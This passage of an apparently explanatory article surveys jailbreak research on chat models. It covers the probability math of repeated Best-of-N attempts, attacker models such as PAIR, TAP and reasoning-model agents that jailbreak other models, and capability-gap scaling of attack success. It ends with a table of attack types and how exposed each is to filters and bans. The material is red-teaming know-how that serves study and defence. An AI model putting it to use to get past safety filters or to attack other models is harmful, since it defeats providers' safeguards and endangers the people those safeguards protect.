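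If every attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

At a success rate of 1%, the attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. At 0.1%, an even chance takes 693 attempts, or about a week at 100 messages a day. On a plan without a fixed cap, the same number of attempts would take just under two hours at one message every ten seconds. These attacks need hundreds or thousands of messages against a model that almost always refuses.

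Researchers can estimate this without repeating the whole attack for each value of *N*. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) uses a set of *M* stored attempts, *k* of which succeeded, and calculates the chance that a random selection of *N* contains at least one success:

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

Here C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose *N* attempts from *M*. If two of 100 stored attempts are successes and ten are selected at random, the chance of selecting at least one success is about 19%. Trying the attempts in random order would take about 34 tries on average to reach the first success.

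*Depth, Not Breadth* warns that the result means little unless the attempts differ. Sending the same prompt repeatedly to a system that always gives the same answer counts as one attempt. A chat model's random sampling provides some variation, but extra attempts are useless if a filter blocks every version of the request.

Predictions for large numbers of attempts are also uncertain. Earlier work found that the success rate follows a power law, a curve that becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and researchers have used it to extrapolate from 100 attempts to 1,000. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the data follow a clean power law and attributes an apparent speed-up at large numbers of attempts to the limited size of the datasets. A success rate measured over 100 messages is therefore weak evidence about what an attacker could do with 1,000.

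The successful prompts aren't very reliable either. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) took text prompts that had worked once and sent each one another 100 times at a temperature of 1. On average, they produced harmful replies only about 30% of the time, with rates ranging from about 15% on Google's Gemini models to 46% on Claude Sonnet. The paper concludes that the attack exploits randomness rather than discovering reliable patterns. This doesn't matter to someone who wanted one answer and got it, but it makes the prompts less useful to share or reuse.

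Batch-level monitoring is the biggest obstacle to Best-of-N, because the attacker sends hundreds of near copies of one harmful request and nearly all of them fail.

### Prompts written by another model

A language model can also do the rewriting, as in PAIR. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) follows several lines of rewriting at once and drops the weakest. Both need only text, because the attacking model and a judge can work from the target's replies.

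They also need few queries. The PAIR paper's title mentions twenty, and TAP needed fewer than 30 on average in the tests described earlier. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) found that the quality of the judge hardly matters if the attacker can try every prompt. Changing the judge but keeping the attacking model left the success rate within 25 attempts almost the same. A better judge only helped to pick the best prompt in advance.

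Newer attackers can hold a whole conversation. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models a general instruction to jailbreak nine other models. Each attacker planned its own approach and had ten turns for each of 70 harmful requests. Three language models scored the replies from 0 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as a success.

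The reported success rate of 97.14% means that, for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one attacker obtained the highest score from at least one target. With four attackers, nine targets and ten turns, that allows 360 messages per request, spread over nine different models. The results for individual targets are more relevant to someone using one chat product:

| Target | Requests with the highest harm score, from any of the four attackers |
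|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43% |
| GPT-4o | 61.43% |
| o4-mini | 34.29% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.86% |

The conversations made a difference, since the same requests sent directly reached the highest score at most 4.28% of the time on any target. But Hagendorff and colleagues tested the models with a one-sentence system prompt, without a chat product's own instructions or any account limits. The judges agreed only moderately by one of the two measures. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and PAIR and TAP failed on every request to GPT-5 in the comparison described earlier.

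A conversation of ten messages fits within almost any cap and gives the provider little to detect. Server-side filters are a bigger obstacle, as they are for prompts written by people. The attacker also needs a model that will carry out the attack and can do it well. Qwen3 235B obtained the highest score on only 12.86% of requests, mainly because it revealed its plans to its targets. It also sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

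### Whether more capable models are harder to break

Panfilov and colleagues studied whether this kind of attack will keep working as targets improve. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so they would not refuse to act as attackers. They then tested over 600 attacker-target pairs with PAIR, TAP and two other methods, using 50 HarmBench requests and up to 25 attempts each. The 29 targets included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

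They measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. If the attacker scores *a* and the target scores *t*, both as fractions, the capability gap is

gap = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t))

The gap is positive if the attacker is more capable and negative if the target is. Across most of the targets, the typical relationship was

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(1.73 × gap − 0.79))

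The strongest attacker scored about 62% on MMLU-Pro. The formula gives these predictions for targets of different strength:

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Gap | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.49 | 51% |
| 62% | 0 | 31% |
| 75% | −0.61 | 14% |
| 85% | −1.25 | 5% |

On this account, an attacker using an open model is much less likely to succeed once the target is clearly more capable than that model. The protection is temporary because the success rate depends on the difference in capability, so a better open model makes every older chat model easier to attack. Panfilov and colleagues also predict that people will become less effective attackers once models exceed human capability.

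Davies is more sceptical. He compared capability with robustness in a competition that UK AISI ran with Gray Swan, where people attacked models in many situations. More capable models tended to be somewhat more robust, but the differences were small compared with the fortyfold increase in the time his own team needed for its attacks. He attributes that increase mainly to separate classifiers and targeted training.

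The two findings partly concern different things, because Panfilov and colleagues allowed 25 attempts, while a competition rewards persistence. If a more capable target cut the chance of success per attempt from 5% to 0.5%, the attacker's chance of at least one success would fall from 72% to 12% over 25 attempts, but would stay above 99% over 1,000. Capability could therefore protect a chat product with strict limits on attempts better than a system that people can attack for weeks. Neither source tests this possible explanation.

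Other results support Davies's emphasis on investment. His team took 30 times as long to break the same model on biology as on other subjects, which its general capability can't explain. In Cisco's multi-turn tests, 24.68% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.4, but only about 12% against the smaller Mini and Nano versions. Panfilov and colleagues also found that four early Llama models were much harder to break than their MMLU-Pro scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training.

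Training can also make a small attacker stronger than its general capability suggests. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey that also covers later work, describes trained attackers with only 1 billion parameters that jailbroke much larger models. Panfilov and colleagues accept that their formula may not cover this case, but say attackers trained on one target often do badly on newer ones. The IHO attacker discussed earlier is an exception that transferred well from an open model to a newer closed one.

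A capability gap therefore gives some protection against an untrained attacking model limited to a few dozen messages. It is much weaker evidence that a product can resist trained attackers or experienced people.

### Suffixes compared with the alternatives

For someone with only a chat window, hand-written prompts, multi-turn conversations and model-written prompts are more practical than gradient-made suffixes. The attacker can adapt them to the product, and the better ones need few messages. A transferred suffix needs even fewer, but if it fails, the attacker learns little from the reply about how to improve it.

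Suffixes could still be useful as part of a larger attack. Gleave says that transfer from open models has become less effective as companies' training methods have diverged, and he sees black-box searches such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking as the successor. He thinks the strongest attack relies mainly on social engineering and uses optimisation to make the result reliable. The random-search attack of 2024 worked in a similar way, but its optimisation step needed log-probabilities.

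The query counts in the table are rough. Most of the evidence comes from APIs, and none of it measures success rates on a consumer chat product.

| Attack | Information needed from the target | Queries to the target | Preparation outside the product | Exposure to filters and bans | Latest evidence on closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct gradient search (GCG) | Weights and gradients | Not possible in a chat window; about 256,000 evaluations on an open model | None beyond access to the weights | None while the search runs on the attacker's computer | Cannot run on closed models |
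| Transferred suffix | Reply text, to see whether it worked | One to a few | A full search on one or more open models | High for filters, low for bans | No successes on GPT-5 in one test; higher rates on some older models |
| Search with log-probabilities | Log-probabilities from an API | About 1,200 at the median for PAL | An open model to screen candidates, in some versions | High for filters; bans depend on API monitoring | High success on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models in 2024; the newest models mostly hide the numbers |
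| Search using block signals | Whether the filter blocked the message | 660,000 to 800,000 against strong filters | Months of development and a jailbreak for the chat model | Designed to get past filters; very high for bans | Worked on Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters in 2025, on accounts exempt from bans |
| Hand-written prompt | Reply text | One for a working prompt; dozens or hundreds for a new one | Little, or weeks of expert work on the strongest models | High for filters on weapons; bans depend on the number of failures | Timm and colleagues: hundreds of universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol |
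| Multi-turn conversation | Reply text | About five to ten per conversation | Little | High for filters on replies or whole conversations; moderate for bans | Conley and Chang: 7.89% to 88.30% across 15 models, without product filters |
| Best-of-N | Whether any reply is harmful | Hundreds or thousands on a model that rarely complies | A program that varies the prompt | High for filters, very high for bans | *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*: successful text prompts worked again about 30% of the time in 2024 |
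| Model-written prompts | Reply text | About 10 to 30 | An attacking model, sometimes with special training | High for filters, low to moderate for bans | Hagendorff and colleagues: 61.43% on GPT-4o and 2.86% on Claude 4 Sonnet; PAIR and TAP failed on GPT-5 in another test |
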